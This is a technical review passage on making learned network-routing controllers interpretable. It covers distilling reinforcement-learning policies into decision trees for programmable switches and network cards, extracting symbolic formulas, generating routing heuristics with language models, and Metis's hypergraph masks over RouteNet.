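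The result is harder to read than a tree because an engineer must compare a state's distance from every central point to find out which formula applies. Deproost and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between regions may offer little insight. The selection rule omits a useful part of VIPER's weight. It selects states where the student's action has a low Q-value, without subtracting that Q-value from the value of the teacher's action. If both paths are congested, every action has a low Q-value, and the program may add formulas there even though the student is already making the best available choice.

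## Running extracted trees in switches and browsers

A distilled tree needs far less computing power than its teacher, so it can run where a neural network is too slow or does not fit. For routing, the most useful place to run it is the switch, which can apply a small tree to each packet on arrival instead of waiting for an answer from a neural network in a distant controller.

### What a switch can compute

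A programmable switch passes each packet through a fixed series of stages. Each stage holds match-action tables, whose entries pair a pattern with an action, such as "if the destination is server 7, use port 3". Engineers define the tables and the order of lookups in P4, a programming language for switches.

Neural networks are hard to run in a switch because they repeatedly multiply inputs by weights, add the results and apply a nonlinear function to the sum. *Pegasus* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a widely used switch architecture supports integer addition and subtraction, bit shifts and bitwise logic, but not multiplication, division or floating-point numbers. Storing every answer in advance works only for tiny inputs, because a table for an *n*-bit input needs 2ⁿ entries. A 21-bit input needs about two million entries, more than the Tofino 2 switch chip can hold. Each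 of that chip's pipelines has 20 stages, each with 10 megabits of ordinary memory and half a megabit of TCAM, a memory that compares a packet with many patterns at once.

A decision tree only compares numbers with thresholds, which a switch does well, but its inputs can be hard to store. A packet carries its own destination and size, whereas features that depend on earlier packets take up scarce registers. Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues (2025) report in *SpliDT* that the first Tofino chip can track about 100,000 flows with four stored features each, or 65,000 with six. Their system divides a tree into parts that use the same registers in turn, which allows up to five times as many features. They built it to classify traffic, where the history of each flow matters. Routing can need fewer registers, because one utilisation figure per port serves every flow that uses the port.

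### From a tree to P4 rules

A two-level tree applies at most two tests to each packet and has at most four leaves. For example, if a switch's tree tests a packet's destination and then its size, the tree is equivalent to four rules, one for each leaf.

| Destination | Packet size | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Under 512 bytes | Use port 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 512 bytes or more | Use port 2 |
| 6 to 10 | Under 512 bytes | Use port 3 |
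| 6 to 10 | 512 bytes or more | Use port 4 |

Putting all four rules in one table can take many entries, because TCAM stores patterns of fixed and free bits, not ranges. If the size field has 11 bits, "under 512" takes one pattern, because it only requires the top two bits to be 0. "Under 500" takes six. When a rule tests several inputs, the pattern counts multiply, so a rule that tests ten inputs with six patterns each would need about 60 million entries. *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (2025) gives the example of a tree with ten inputs that needs more than 300 billion entries in a single table, and proposes a separate lookup for each level instead. The packet carries a short code that records whether it went left or right at each test so far, and the switch looks up this code in the next table to find the next test.

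ART, a routing system from 2024, keeps the thresholds in registers. A chain of if-else statements in the P4 program compares each packet with the stored thresholds and sets the output port. The controller can install a new tree by writing new numbers to the registers, without restarting the switch.

### ART: a tree in every switch

ART stands for Adaptive Routing with Trees. Angi, Sacco and colleagues (2024), in *Routing with ART*, train a separate reinforcement learner for each switch. The learner's state consists of the packet's destination, the packet's size and the utilisation of the port, and its action is the port to use. The reward for agent *i* is

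$$R_i=\frac{1}{1+\text{latency}}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{traffic on the port}}{\text{port capacity}}$$

where λ sets how heavily a busy port counts against the choice. With λ = 1 and latency in milliseconds, a port with a latency of 1 ms and 90% utilisation earns 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. A slower but emptier port, at 3 ms and 20%, earns 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the learner comes to prefer it. The unit matters a great deal. With latency in seconds, the first term would be above 0.99 for both ports, and utilisation alone would effectively decide.

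The learners run in the controller. For every packet, the switch sends the controller a short digest with the destination, the size and a timestamp. The controller uses these to calculate latency and reward. After every 1,000 packets, it distils the current policy into a tree, using VIPER's resampling step, and installs the tree's top two levels in the switch. Angi and colleagues chose 1,000 as a compromise between quick reactions and low overhead.

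The tests of ART ran in Mininet, a program that emulates a network in software, with 9 switches, 10 servers and links of 100 megabits per second (Mbps). Trees with one level matched the neural policy in about 60% of decisions, and trees with two levels matched it in 99.9%. A third level brought no improvement.

The comparison covered OSPF, a standard protocol that ignores how busy the links are; QR-SDN, a central controller that learns a table of Q-values; and IN-RL, which runs a reinforcement learner inside each switch through external C++ functions. At 10% to 20% load, OSPF had a lower round-trip time than all three learned systems. ART beat OSPF from 30% load upwards, while QR-SDN and IN-RL did so only at 30% to 40% and at 70% to 90%. ART also had the highest throughput. Packet loss was similar for all four up to 30% load, and ART lost the fewest packets from 50% to 90%.

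Angi and colleagues attribute the poor results at low load to the computing time that learning requires. But a two-level tree adds only two comparisons per packet, so in ART's case the constant stream of digests is a more likely cause. In this test, OSPF would have been better for an operator whose links are usually 20% full.

The baselines also limit what the results show. OSPF as tested cannot avoid a busy link, so any scheme that reacts to load has an advantage once congestion begins. No experiment runs the neural policy in place of the trees, which would have measured how much performance is lost in distillation. The low-load results are also inconsistent. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Management of Softwarized Networks* (Angi, 2025) presents both ART and ROAR, an earlier system that keeps a neural network beside each switch and updates the routes every 10,000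 packets. In ROAR's tests, on a similar emulated network, QR-SDN had the lowest round-trip time at 10% to 20% load, but in ART's tests it did worse than OSPF at the same loads.

### What one of ART's trees can tell an operator

The neural policy's state includes port utilisation, but the installed rules split on destination and packet size. Between updates, the switch therefore sends packets with the same destination and size to the same port, however full that port becomes. ART responds to congestion because the controller keeps replacing the tree.

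A fidelity of 99.9% therefore shows only that destination and size were enough to predict almost all of the neural policy's choices in the tested states. Utilisation may have changed too little to alter a decision, or the policy may have made little use of it. In either case, the score does not show that a tree contains a rule for avoiding congestion.

The choice of switches makes the score even easier to achieve. Angi and colleagues measured it on the four upper switches of a two-layer network. In the usual layout, servers attach to the lower switches, and every lower switch connects to every upper one. A lower switch can send traffic up through any of the four upper switches, but an upper switch has only one direct route down to each server. If ART's network follows this layout, the destination alone determines the right port on the tested switches, and the five untested lower switches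 choose the path. Each upper switch would also need five ports to reach the lower switches, while a two-level tree can output at most four. If traffic were spread evenly over five ports, such a tree could match at most 80% of correct decisions. The score was 99.9%, so the neural policies probably hardly used some of the ports.

An operator can still learn from reading a single tree. For example, the rules in the table above send small and large packets for the same server through different ports. A single transfer usually contains both, so its packets may arrive out of order, which can make the sender slow down. An engineer reading the rules would notice this within a minute, but might never find it in a neural network's weights.

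To learn what the controller will do when port 2 fills up, the operator would have to compare successive trees alongside records of utilisation, because a single tree does not show this. A full 100 Mbps link carries 1,000 full-size packets in 0.12 seconds, so a switch that receives a new tree every 1,000 packets could receive 30,000 trees in an hour. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the controller would have to produce a new tree every 1.2 milliseconds. A tree that tested utilisation directly could remain in place for longer, and its rules would include the response to congestion. The switch should have enough memory for this, since it would need to store only one extra number per port.

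### Network cards and browsers

In 2020, Meng and colleagues measured how much time trees save outside switches. AuTO's neural scheduler for long flows took 62 milliseconds per decision on average, while the tree that Metis extracted from it took about 2.3 milliseconds, making it 26.8 times faster. At 1 Gbps, a sender can transmit only about 290 kilobytes in 2.3 milliseconds, so many more flows last long enough to benefit from a decision. On a data-mining workload, the tree could schedule 33% more flows, carrying 46% more bytes. When Meng and colleagues let the tree schedule medium-sized flows, which the original system had left to simple queues, average completion times fell by 1.5% on one workload and 4.4% on the other, although the tree had not been trained on flows of that size.

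They also ran the tree on a Netronome network card, using about 1,000 lines of code. A decision took 9.37 microseconds, less time than it takes to send a full-size packet at 1 Gbps. They left programmable switches to future work.

For Pensieve, the tree mainly reduced download time. The neural network added 1,370 kilobytes to the video page and 9.36 seconds to its loading time on a 1.2 Mbps connection, while the tree added 60 milliseconds. The difference shrinks on faster connections, and at 50 Mbps the neural network would download in about 0.2 seconds. The tree also reduced the extra memory used during playback by a factor of four on average, regardless of connection speed.

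The strongest hardware evidence comes from congestion control. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) needed each decision within about 2 microseconds, on a network card with no floating-point arithmetic and only hundreds of bytes of memory for the policy. A reduced version of their original 2,753-parameter recurrent network took 450 microseconds per decision, a simpler network without recurrence took 17, and the distilled trees took 0.9.

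On seven real cards with 64 competing flows, the simpler neural network delivered 31% of the link's capacity as useful data and lost about 60,000 packets per flow. The trees delivered 86% and lost fewer than two packets per flow. With 16 flows, the neural network delivered slightly more, 91% against 86%. The two performed almost identically in a simulator that gave them the same decision time, so the trees' advantage on the cards came from speed. Fuhrer and colleagues then ran the trees on a 64-host cluster, where they controlled congestion in every type of test, while each of two established hand-written algorithms failed in some.

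The faster policy was still hard to read. A single small tree of the kind Metis produces fitted on the card but performed poorly, so Fuhrer and colleagues used up to ten trees of depth four and added their outputs together. No single path through one tree gives the final action, so an engineer cannot read off a rule. To explain the policy, the researchers fed it nine artificial combinations of past and present congestion and recorded its response. For example, it raised the sending rate by 15% on an idle network that had just been congested, but by only 5% on one that had also been idle before.

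*BULB* (2023) applies distillation to load balancing in data centres, which is closer to traffic engineering. Its agent sets link weights that servers use to spread their traffic, instead of deciding about each flow. Converting the agent's neural network to a tree made decisions 175 times faster and reduced performance by 2%. Average flow completion times were up to 36.6% better than with ECMP, the standard method of spreading flows evenly over equally short paths. ECMP is a more demanding baseline than the single-path routing in ART's comparison, though BULB's results come from a simulator.

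### Other ways to put learning in the switch

Later systems have moved away from ART's design. In *LEAP*, Sajid, Arockia Selvarathinam and colleagues present a framework for explainable routing that installs distilled trees in P4 switches. These trees copy a neural network that identifies types of traffic, such as video or voice, but the routing policy remains a separate neural network in the controller, where it sets link weights. Distillation shrank the classifier from 6.2 megabytes to 112 kilobytes. The distilled version took 15 microseconds per flow on an emulated switch, compared with more than 25 for a query to the controller. At heavy load, LEAP carried 18.2 Gbps and OSPF carried 12.3 Gbps. The paper's latency figures are unreliable, since the text gives 28.5 microseconds where the results table gives 28.5 milliseconds. Even if the classifier works as described, that is not evidence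 that a routing policy would still work after distillation.

In *EnvelopeTC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents at the edge of the network grow trees from live traffic without a teacher. Each tree's inputs include utilisation, queue length, loss and delay. To get a training example, an agent tries two permitted actions on a small share of the traffic and records which worked better. When conditions shift, it starts exploring again. The central controller limits the agents by setting minimum and maximum rates for each path and deciding whether they may reroute traffic. Every action is logged, and the controller can reverse it.

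On a software testbed with 1,024 hosts, EnvelopeTC raised average utilisation of the core links to 84.0%, against 62.0% for ECMP, while the busiest link stayed at 86.4%. Higher average utilisation is better here because otherwise idle capacity carried traffic. The controller's coordination reduced how often agents that shared a bottleneck reversed each other's routes, from 4.3 times a second to 0.4. ART's agents also act independently, but Angi and colleagues describe no such coordination between them.

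EnvelopeTC's trees change as often as the traffic does, so they are no easier to follow than ART's. An operator can instead read the limits on the trees' actions, which change more slowly. For example, a path that the controller has closed to rerouting stays closed whatever the tree recommends. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the limits do not guarantee good performance across the whole network, because permitted actions can still conflict.

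Simpler learners can run in the switch without distillation. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Path Selection for Programmable Networks* (2025) keeps the probability of choosing each path in a register, replaces multiplication with bit shifts and looks up the one difficult function in a precomputed table. Its test network had five software switches and two paths. *In-Network Q-Learning-Based Packet Forwarding for Delay Sensitive Applications* (Cianfrani, 2025) proposes a Q-learning rule that runs at the full speed of the link and picks the path with the lowest latency. An operator can inspect a few stored probabilities or Q-values directly, but these values cannot express as complicated a policy as a neural network can.

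Neural networks are also becoming feasible on switches. Pegasus cuts the input into small pieces, looks up a precomputed result for each and adds the results. Two 8-bit inputs then need two tables of 256 entries instead of one with 65,536. To save more space, it groups similar inputs with a small tree of threshold tests and stores one approximate result per group. Zhang and colleagues found that Pegasus, running on a P4 switch, classified traffic 17.2% more accurately than Leo, a system built on decision trees. They did not test routing, but their result shows that a switch can run some neural networks. The case for using a tree instead then depends on whether the tree is smaller or whether somebody will read it.

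## Extracting formulas for continuous routing decisions

A formula can represent a smooth routing policy directly, whereas a regression tree can output split ratios only in steps and so needs many leaves to approximate the policy closely.

The number of leaves a tree needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a teacher raises the northern path's share steadily by 20 percentage points as demand grows. If a tree must stay within 1 point of the teacher, each leaf can cover at most 2 points of the rise, so the tree needs 10 leaves. If the share also rises by 20 points with the delay on the southern path, the two rises within a leaf must add up to no more than 2 points, and the tree needs at least 400 leaves. A third input of the same kind raises the minimum to 27,000 leaves, while a formula needs only one more term for each input.

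Steps also make the split jump back and forth when demand hovers around a threshold, and each jump can cause packets to arrive out of order. Trees are better for abrupt decisions, since one test can show whether a path is working.

Meng and colleagues use regression trees for continuous actions, so *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Singh, Marouani and colleagues, 2025) is wrong to go further and claim that Metis's tree distillation does not apply to them. The argument for using formulas depends on how many leaves a tree needs.

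### Two links and one number

Singh and colleagues trained controllers for a site with two links to the rest of its company. One is a 6 megabit-per-second (Mbps) MPLS link, a private connection from a carrier. The other is a 15 Mbps Internet link, which also carries 5 to 8 Mbps of background traffic. The controllers can observe this background traffic only through the delay and loss it causes.

Every two seconds the controller reads ten measurements, including the demand, delay, loss and utilisation on each link, and outputs one number:

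$$a=2\,\frac{n_m/C_m}{n_m/C_m+n_i/C_i}-1$$

Here *n* is the number of flows on a link, *C* is the link's capacity, and the subscripts *m* and *i* stand for MPLS and Internet. Every flow uses MPLS at *a* = 1 and the Internet link at *a* = −1. At *a* = 0 the flows divide in proportion to capacity, which puts 29% of them on MPLS. The value of *a* is a target, and the system assigns each new flow to whichever link brings the actual ratio closer to it.

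### A sum of one-variable functions

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on each connection, where an ordinary neural network has a weight. The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\psi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

The theorem needs two layers of curves, ψ and Φ. Singh and colleagues use only one layer, so the controller's output is a plain sum:

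$$a=\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)+\dots+\psi_{10}(x_{10})$$

An engineer can plot the ten curves and see what each measurement contributes. But a sum cannot express interactions between measurements, such as Internet delay counting for more when demand is high.

The researchers first train this network with PPO, the policy-gradient method, for 100,000 steps in a simulator that models individual packets. A conventional neural network estimates values during training, but the finished controller does not need it. The researchers then drop the curves that contribute almost nothing and fit a simple function, such as a square, a logarithm or an exponential, to each remaining curve. The sum of these functions is the formula, and further reinforcement learning can fine-tune its coefficients.

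With a reward that penalises packet loss, the result was

$$a\approx 1.9-1.1\Big(\tfrac{2\Delta\lambda}{3}+1\Big)^2-\tfrac{2\lambda_i}{5}+\tfrac{10d_i}{3}+\tfrac{u_i}{10}$$

Suppose demand has just risen by a tenth of the two links' combined capacity, and the Internet link has a delay of 20 milliseconds, a utilisation of 50%, and demand equal to half its capacity.

| Term | Value | Contribution to *a* |
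|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.900 |
| Δλ, recent change in demand | 0.1 | −1.252 |
| λᵢ, demand on the Internet link | 0.5 | −0.200 |
| dᵢ, Internet delay in seconds | 0.02 | +0.067 |
| uᵢ, Internet utilisation | 0.5 | +0.050 |
| Total | | 0.565 |

To convert 0.565 into a share of flows, we add 1 and halve the result, which gives 0.783. The flows then divide in the ratio 0.783 × 6 to 0.217 × 15, or 4.70 to 3.26, so 59% of them go on MPLS. If demand had risen by three tenths of capacity instead, *a* would have been 0.23 and the MPLS share 39%.

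The formula therefore favours the MPLS link while demand is steady and moves flows to the larger Internet link when demand rises. Delay on the Internet link moves some of them back to the MPLS link. The sign of λᵢ, the demand on the Internet link, looks wrong because a higher λᵢ lowers *a* and sends still more flows to that link. The formula has no term for total demand, so λᵢ probably serves as a proxy for it.

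The formula also has no term that measures the MPLS link. Only the controller's own flows used that link in the simulation, so measuring it would have added little information. If a fault halved the link's capacity in a real network, the formula would respond only indirectly, when slower transfers kept more flows open and raised Δλ. An engineer who reads the formula can see this gap and add a term for MPLS delay.

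### Searching for a short equation

Symbolic regression finds an equation that fits a set of examples without knowing the equation's form in advance. Singh and colleagues applied it to an ordinary PPO policy with two layers of 64 units. They ran the policy, recorded its states and actions, and searched for a short equation that reproduced the actions.

The search treats an equation as a sequence of symbols. The expression 2 − 8Δλ, for example, becomes "minus, 2, times, 8, Δλ". A neural network writes many such sequences one symbol at a time, and the program scores each by how closely it matches the recorded actions. Training then makes the network more likely to write sequences like the best ones. For the loss reward, the search found

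$$a\approx \exp\Big(-\tfrac{(11\Delta\lambda+10\,l_i)^2}{4}\Big)$$

where *l*ᵢ is the loss rate on the Internet link. This is shorter than the KAN formula but behaves more strangely. In the worked example, with no loss, it puts 73% of flows on MPLS instead of 59%. Because of the square, a fall in demand has the same effect as an equal rise, and both move flows to the Internet link. Loss on the Internet link also moves flows towards it.

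Singh and colleagues noticed the odd sign on loss and suggest a reason for it. After a loss, many senders slow down, so new flows can claim capacity that background traffic would otherwise take. They also suggest that the measurements may simply arrive too late, but they do not test either explanation. For the reward based on throughput, the search gave

$$a\approx\frac{2-8\Delta\lambda-20d_m-10\,l_i}{\exp(\lambda_i-u_i)}$$

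which again sends flows towards the lossy link. It is also hard to read because its inputs interact. While the numerator is positive, a larger gap between λᵢ and *u*ᵢ sends more flows to the Internet link. When a surge in demand makes the numerator negative, the same gap sends more to MPLS.

The KAN formula for throughput also has a negative sign on Internet loss. The effect of this term is modest but not negligible. At 15% loss, the term lowers *a* by 0.14, enough to cut a 59% MPLS share to about 50%. Singh and colleagues call it negligible because loss in their simulation stays below about 15%.

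All the policies earned similar rewards over 100 test episodes, shown here as the mean and standard deviation. Higher is better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Policy | Throughput reward | Loss reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | −6.28 ± 1.79 | −13.13 ± 3.49 |
| One-layer KAN | −6.27 ± 1.66 | −13.28 ± 3.13 |
| Formula from the KAN | −6.31 ± 1.65 | −13.56 ± 3.37 |
| Equation from the search | −6.29 ± 1.80 | −13.35 ± 3.28 |

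The largest gap in mean reward is 0.43, between the ordinary network and the KAN formula on loss. The standard error of each mean is about 0.35, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Two formulas performed almost equally well even though they place 14% of the flows differently in the worked example, so a good reward does not show that a formula reproduces the decisions of the network it came from.

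The trained policies compare less favorably with a hand-written rule than the table suggests. The rule, which places flows in proportion to link capacity, avoided packet loss in 22% of time steps, while the best trained policies did so in about 30%. The task is also small, with one site, two links and one output. Singh and colleagues leave more complex problems to future work.

### Earlier formulas for congestion control

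Symbolic regression had already worked on Aurora, the controller that sets how fast a sender transmits. In *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained a policy the same way as Aurora's, recorded its decisions and searched for rules with genetic programming. Genetic programming starts from random expressions, keeps those that best reproduce the recorded decisions, alters them at random and repeats the process.

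The search can use building blocks suited to networks, including an operator for the slope of a recent series of measurements, so a rule can test whether delay is rising. An added flag records whether the sender is still recovering from congestion, which gives the rules a simple memory that an ordinary decision tree lacks. The resulting tree has formulas in its tests. It raises the sending rate while conditions are stable, slows the increase when delay starts to climb, and cuts the rate when congestion sets in.

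A single set of rules did not suit every network, so Sharan and colleagues grouped network conditions into four ranges, trained a separate policy for each range and distilled each policy into a tree. A simple classifier picks the tree that best matches current conditions. The four trees have nearly the same structure and differ mostly in their thresholds and in how strongly they react, so an engineer who understands one can follow the others.

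They tested the rules on an emulated network against Aurora and two widely used hand-written algorithms, CUBIC and BBR.

| Controller | Time per decision (µs) | Throughput on a lossy 30 Mbps link (Mbps) | Squared error on a link of changing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | under 10 | 1.27 | 126.07 |
| BBR | under 10 | 25.76 | 123.82 |
| Aurora | 864 | 27.55 | 53.22 |
| One set of rules | 23 | 28.40 | 85.03 |
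| Four branches | 37 | 28.55 | 43.83 |

The last column shows how much the sending rate differed from the link's capacity, which alternated between 20 and 40 Mbps. Aurora tracked the capacity more closely than the single set of rules did, but less closely than the rules with branching.

Surprisingly, the rules beat the neural policy. Sharan and colleagues suggest that a symbolic form suits congestion control. They tested this idea by distilling Aurora into a neural network half its size, then distilling that network into rules. These rules earned an average return of 687, compared with 641 for the smaller network, which supports the suggestion, but both were far below Aurora's 832. The branched rules also had an advantage unrelated to their form, because their teachers, unlike Aurora, were specialists.

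### Formulas in the operator's own vocabulary

Readers can understand a formula only if they understand its variables. The load-balancing controller has ten inputs with plain meanings, but a mobile network reports dozens of technical measurements for every phone and cell. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore put a layer of named concepts between the measurements and the formula. They tested their system, DeRAN, on a real indoor 5G network with 14 phones.

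One of their tasks resembles choosing split ratios. A controller divides a cell's radio capacity among three classes of traffic: broadband, low-latency services and simple devices such as sensors. The three shares must add up to 100%.

Experts first name the concepts and list the measurements that each may use. "Low-latency stress", for instance, depends only on signal quality and delay. A small neural network for each concept turns its measurements into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these networks until a weighted sum of the concepts comes close to the teacher's outputs. DeRAN then freezes the networks, discards the weighted sum and uses symbolic regression to find a formula for each traffic class. The low-latency class received

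$$z=1.74c_1+1.26c_1^2+0.62c_1c_2-0.74c_3$$

where *c*₁ is low-latency stress, *c*₂ is the load on the three classes and *c*₃ is channel quality. With a load of 0.5 and a channel quality of 0.6, raising the stress from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.02 to 2.00. The class therefore claims little capacity until its users are in difficulty, and then claims a great deal.

A final component, the shield, checks the proposed action, rescales shares that do not add up to 100%, and corrects other violations of fixed limits. If another small neural network classifies the action as risky, the shield replaces it with one that worked in a similar recorded situation.

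Lu and colleagues compared DeRAN with Metis's regression trees and with SymbXRL, which describes a controller's behaviour in logical statements. All three learned from the same recorded decisions. Size is the number of symbols in a formula or statement, or the number of nodes in a tree.

| Method | Average reward per step | Size | 99th-percentile decision time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRAN | 0.71 | 56 | 265 |
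| SymbXRL | 0.65 | 206 | 950 |
| Metis | 0.43 | 532 | 110 |

DeRAN earned 78% of the teacher's total reward. Lu and colleagues attribute Metis's low score to its hard splits, which cannot express a smooth trade-off between three classes, but their ablations suggest this is only part of the reason.

| Version of DeRAN | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|
| Complete | 78% |
| Weighted sum of concepts instead of formulas | 74% |
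| Neural network on the concepts instead of formulas | 87% |
| Formulas on raw measurements, without concepts | 58% |
| Without the shield | 62% |

Formulas fitted to raw measurements also did badly, so the trees' inputs probably explain much of their deficit. Fitting a tree to the four concepts would have settled this, but the paper reports no such test. The formulas score only 4 points higher than a simple weighted sum, while the concepts add 20 points and the shield adds 16. The baselines apparently ran without a shield. If the two tables use the same scale, SymbXRL earned about 72% of the teacher's reward, more than DeRAN did without its shield.

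The size comparison also favours DeRAN because the count of 56 includes the formulas but not the neural networks that compute the concepts. An operator can read how stress affects the allocation, but not exactly how the system arrived at a stress of 0.8. Restricting each concept to a short list of measurements partly addresses this problem, and Lu and colleagues check which measurements drive each concept.

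The shield improves reliability more than reward. Users missed their throughput target in 3.6% of cases with the complete system, compared with 17.6% without the shield and 7.4% with the teacher.

For yes-or-no decisions, DeRAN produces rules instead of formulas. During training each condition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and multiplying the degrees stands in for "and", so that gradients exist. Afterwards the conditions become strict tests. The rules for handing a phone over to a neighbouring cell were:

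- If the neighbour's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47, switch.
- Otherwise, if the present signal is below 0.32 and the neighbour's is above 0.58, switch.
- Otherwise, if service has degraded by more than 0.50, the neighbour's signal is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42, switch.
- Otherwise, stay.

These rules, together with the shield, achieved 87% of the teacher's reward. Whenever the second rule's conditions hold, the neighbour's signal is better by at least 0.26, so the first rule already fires unless the neighbour's load is 0.47 or more. The second rule therefore only moves phones with a poor signal into busy cells. That may be the right choice, but an operator can now see this in the rules and decide whether to allow it.

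DeRAN's approach could carry over to a network with a few paths, where experts might define concepts such as "spare capacity on the northern route". A wide-area network with thousands of demands would instead need one rule that applies to every demand and path, because a separate formula for each demand would be as unreadable as the neural network.

### Writing the code directly

A short program can apply such a rule, and a language model can write that program without any neural controller to copy. In *Automated Heuristic Design for Network Operations*, Namvar, Gallego and colleagues (2026) argue that neural models have largely failed to replace hand-written rules in production networks because the models are complex and opaque. They propose using AI to write better rules instead. They tested this idea on decoding 5G signals, but other researchers have tried it on traffic engineering.

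*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that Microsoft uses, which sends small demands along their shortest paths and optimises the rest. Its system, Robusta, finds traffic on which this method does badly and compares the method's decisions with the optimal ones. A language model uses the differences to suggest improvements and then rewrites the method's code. Robusta repeats the process separately for different kinds of difficult traffic, producing a set of specialised programs.

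In one kind of difficult traffic, a few large demands shared bottleneck links with many small ones. The original method placed the small demands first and left too little capacity for the large ones. The new program serves the largest demands first, a change engineers can easily understand.

On a 20-node network, Robusta's programs reduced the original method's worst shortfall from the optimum by 99.5%. FunSearch, an earlier system that has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, reduced it by 86%. The running times were about the same. The improvement was smaller on a 196-node network, where the original method fell up to 46% short of the optimum and code that Robusta had developed on the smaller network fell up to 27% short.

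A program that does well on average can still make some traffic much worse. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, address this with TAILOR, which scores a new program by its worst results relative to an existing one. For each traffic matrix *I*, it computes the difference in cost between the new program *H*′ and the old one *H*:

$$\Delta(I)=H'(I)-H(I)$$

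The score is the average of the worst 5% of these differences. Suppose that in 100 tests the five worst changes in maximum link utilisation are +2, −1, −2, −3 and −6 percentage points. Their average is −2, so the new program passes even though it made one case worse. A negative score over all traffic guarantees that the new program is better on average and that its average shortfall from the optimum is smaller in the worst 5% of cases. Calculating the score doesn't require computing the optimum.

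In traffic engineering, TAILOR's task was to lower the maximum link utilisation relative to shortest-path routing on five network topologies. The researchers tested each finished program on about 28,000 new cases and certified four of the five as improvements with 99% confidence. All five programs calculate the shortest-path routing and use it unless their own routing is better. This safeguard is a few lines of code that an operator can check by reading.

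The certificate covers only traffic similar to the test traffic, and shortest-path routing is as weak a baseline here as OSPF was for ART. No published work compares Robusta or TAILOR with a neural traffic engineering controller or with a formula extracted from one. The choice of language model also matters, since the results above came from Claude Opus 5, while the older GPT-4o-mini produced no certified program in 150 attempts across TAILOR's benchmarks.

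Another way to limit mistakes is to restrict what the generated code controls. In *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026), the code only ranks requests and candidate paths, and a trusted program assigns the capacity and rejects any path that breaks a limit. The reported experiments used no language model and instead tuned a rule with ten numerical parameters. On a 28-node network, the tuned rule achieved 95.8% of the best possible score, compared with 95.2% for random search and 94.0% for serving requests in order of priority. Ojaghi and colleagues say this does not establish a benefit from language models. Namvar and colleagues also recommend conventional optimisation when only numbers need adjusting.

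Other work supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker for traffic engineering. *NeRM-Net* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that evolved routing code accepted more flows than the baselines on two standard topologies, but the greedy baseline simply serves requests in order of arrival. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes generated congestion-control code that runs inside the Linux kernel, where Aurora's neural network would be too slow.

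Readable code also lets an expert steer the search. In *EvoMaestro* (2026), a researcher examined successive versions of a program that routes traffic in a large AI computing cluster. He saw that the best versions had converged on two strategies and that earlier time-limited searches had mostly failed. He then added his own ideas to the next round of the search.

A language model can also choose the routes itself, as in *LMTE* (2026), but that leaves the operator with another unreadable controller.

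## Finding the critical path and link choices in a routing controller

An operator can use a neural network for routing and still find out which of its choices matter most. For network-wide controllers, Metis searches for the path-link combinations that most influence the output and gives each combination a mask value from 0 to 1.

A small decision tree could not replace such a controller, even on a small network. Meng and colleagues ran their routing tests on NSFNet, the 14-node map of an early American research network, which has 182 demands. If each demand has three candidate paths, there are about 10⁸⁷ possible routings. A tree with 200 leaves, the size they chose for Pensieve, could output at most 200 of them. A separate tree for each demand would avoid that limit. But moving one demand onto a link delays every other path that uses it, so each tree would need the choices of the other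 181 as inputs.

A tree also has a fixed list of inputs, whereas some neural routing controllers accept any topology. For example, LOGGIA, from *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (2026), takes the network as a graph and outputs a weight for every link. A standard algorithm then finds the paths with the lowest total weight. If an engineer adds a link, a tree would need rebuilding, but LOGGIA's input and output grow to include the new link.

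### Links as vertices, paths as hyperedges

A hypergraph is like an ordinary graph, except that each edge, called a hyperedge, can contain any number of vertices instead of just two. Meng and colleagues treat each link as a vertex and each path as a hyperedge containing all the links on that path. They label each vertex with its link's capacity and each hyperedge with the demand its path serves.

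Their example has eight links and two demands. The controller sends traffic from *a* to *e* over links 2, 5 and 6, and traffic from *a* to *g* over links 1, 3, 6 and 8. An incidence matrix, *I*, records this with one row for each path and one column for each link:

| Path | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Link 6 | Link 7 | Link 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *e* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
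| *a* to *g* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A 1 means that the path uses the link. Each of the seven 1s in the matrix gets its own mask value, so link 6 gets two values because two paths use it. The first path's use of link 6 might matter much more to the controller's output than the second path's use. A measurement of traffic on link 6 could not show this difference.

This representation suits RouteNet, the model inside the controller that Metis examines, because RouteNet's calculations follow the same incidence matrix. RouteNet keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for every link and every path. In each round, it updates each path's state from the states of its links, taken in order, and then updates each link's state by adding up messages from the paths that use it. Rusek and colleagues repeat these updates several times because a path's delay depends on how busy its links are,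 and a link's load depends on the paths that cross it. After the last round, a small neural network turns each path's state into a predicted delay. Each 1 in the matrix therefore marks a link and a path that exchange messages, and a mask value below 1 weakens that exchange.

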